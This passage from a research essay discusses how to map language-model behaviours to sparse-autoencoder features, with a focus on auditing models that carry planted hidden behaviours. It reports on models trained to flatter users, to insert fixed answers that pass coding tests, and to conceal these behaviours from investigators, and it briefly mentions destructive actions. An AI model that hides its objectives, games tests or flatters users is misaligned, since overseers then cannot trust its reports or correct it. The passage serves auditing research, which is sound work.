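A crosscoder, which is an SAE that learns one dictionary for several models at once, can help with this, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. With two models, it reads the activations of both on the same token and gives each feature a single strength but a separate direction vector in each model. If a feature's vector is long in the new model and close to zero in the old one, the feature is probably new. If both vectors are about equally long, the models share the feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses this kind of shared dictionary to compare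 a model before and after fine-tuning. It is less clear how well the approach works when the architecture changes. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in activations, but the paper concludes that the method still needs a lot of work for models this different.

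Even a well-aligned feature may no longer have the same effect, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview. After each update, the provider can easily rerun old conversations and remeasure recall and lift, but it also has to repeat the interventions.

### Testing the table on planted behaviours

Researchers can check a search method on a model where they have planted a behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, partly by looking for SAE features that were very active on suspicious training documents. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

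*AuditBench* repeats the idea on a larger scale. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inserting fixed answers to pass coding tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour. An investigating agent had 16 attempts at each model with each tool and could make ten guesses per attempt.

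With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another language model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAE features added little on any type of model, but they did help with one particular model that criticised AI regulation. Features about governance raised the agent's success on that model from 1 attempt in 16 to 8, although activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, raised it to 14.

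These results are discouraging for SAEs as an investigator's tool, but they are only indirect evidence about a crosswalk. The agent saw features from just 50 general prompts, which might never have triggered the behaviour, while a crosswalk starts from many examples of it. The agent also overlooked evidence it had. For the model that inserted fixed test answers, the SAE features included ones for the input and output formats of programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

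Planted behaviours were also easier to investigate in models trained on documents than in those trained on conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar pattern with a method that compares a model's weights before and after training. The method did very well on the document-trained models but barely beat the baseline on the others. Natural behaviours may be harder still to investigate, since all of these models had a short, narrow round of extra training.

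For a crosswalk, the group would use planted behaviours to estimate $s$, the share of real matches that its search finds. Suppose the search matches 50% of clusters, has a false-match rate of 10%, and finds the right features for 10 of 14 planted behaviours. Correcting for missed and false matches gives a coverage of 65%. But with only 14 cases, $s$ could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%, so coverage could be anywhere from 51% to 100%. With 71 successes in 100 cases, the range for coverage would shrink to about 58% to 78%. Testing the same planted behaviour in several models can't replace testing more behaviours, because the models' results are likely to be similar.

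Researchers who plant a behaviour still don't know which features produce it. One remedy is for the group to steer Llama with a chosen feature in 2% of its answers, run the finished text through Llama without steering, and check whether the group's search leads back to that feature. As with other planted behaviours, the success rate would probably overstate $s$.

Another useful control is to run the same text through the original model. In the informal analysis of concealed objectives, 43 of 65,536 features reportedly passed a Bonferroni correction, although one of the listed examples does not meet the stated threshold. One feature differed between concealing and admitting answers only in the trained model. Another also differed in the original Llama, by half as much as in the trained model. The original Llama had no objective to hide, so this feature was at least partly responding to the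 wording.

### Testing the table by prediction

The Gemini researchers suggested a prediction test in which a language model reads a long written description of Gemini and predicts how Gemini responds to new prompts. This test needs no planted behaviour. The researchers proposed comparing their clusters with SAE features and with a summary of what people say about Gemini on Twitter, but they haven't run the comparison.

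The score has to subtract what the reader could have predicted anyway. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calculates this gain as

$$\text{Sim} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show how much this subtraction matters. They asked language models to predict the outputs of small classifiers, such as ones that guess a person's profession from a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a language model that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, language models scored over 70% when given only the task and the names of the possible answers. They must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

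Explanations helped three of the four readers only slightly, and the fourth did worse with them. The gains were clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where guessing was harder. When the researchers replaced the names of the answers with neutral codes, the best explanation was one that revealed what each code stood for. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including more of the model's errors in the test, adding a baseline that leaks the answers, and using several readers.

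The test of a crosswalk should concentrate on prompts where the model behaves unexpectedly, such as sessions where it gives up but most models would carry on. The most important comparison is between the full table and the same list of clusters without the features. The reader would also need the feature strengths from just before the response, since it can't apply a rule about a feature without knowing whether that feature is active. If the features don't improve the reader's predictions, they don't help anyone anticipate the behaviour, though they may still be useful for changing it.

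### Whether a full table is worth building

There is a good case for mapping only the behaviours that someone already considers important. Most clusters are harmless, and most features represent topics. Interventions take a lot of resources, and the results may no longer hold after the next model update. OpenAI learned a lot about emergent misalignment, and Anthropic learned a lot about destructive actions, without a table of everything else their models do. An SAE-based table would also have missed the emotion and persona vectors that affected the destructive actions.

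A provider could also skip the dictionary and have a language model describe the activations in words. The provider would then not need a fixed list of features or have to align each list with the next. Activation oracles succeeded in the regulation example, which is some evidence for this approach, but one behaviour is little evidence, and such descriptions can contain invented details.

The main argument for a full table is that a selective map covers only behaviours somebody has already noticed. Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio partly to find risks that nobody thought to look for, and they used it to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which was invisible in any single conversation. A selective map also can't show how specific a link is. OpenAI noticed that the "provocative" feature affects two behaviours because it had studied both, but the feature could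 affect 50 others.

The amount of work depends mostly on the grade. Once a provider has pooled the feature strengths, it can test thousands of clusters at grades one and two almost as easily as a few. It could test every cluster at those grades and save interventions and circuit tracing for the behaviours that matter most.

If the provider only wants to know its coverage, it can search for matches to 500 randomly chosen clusters instead of building the full table. This reduces the number of pairs from 1.31 billion to 33 million. The match rate would be accurate to within about 4.4 percentage points, a much smaller error than the one from not knowing how many real matches the search misses. Searching the remaining 19,500 clusters would help the provider look up a particular behaviour or find out what else a feature does, but it would learn more about its coverage by planting another 50 behaviours.
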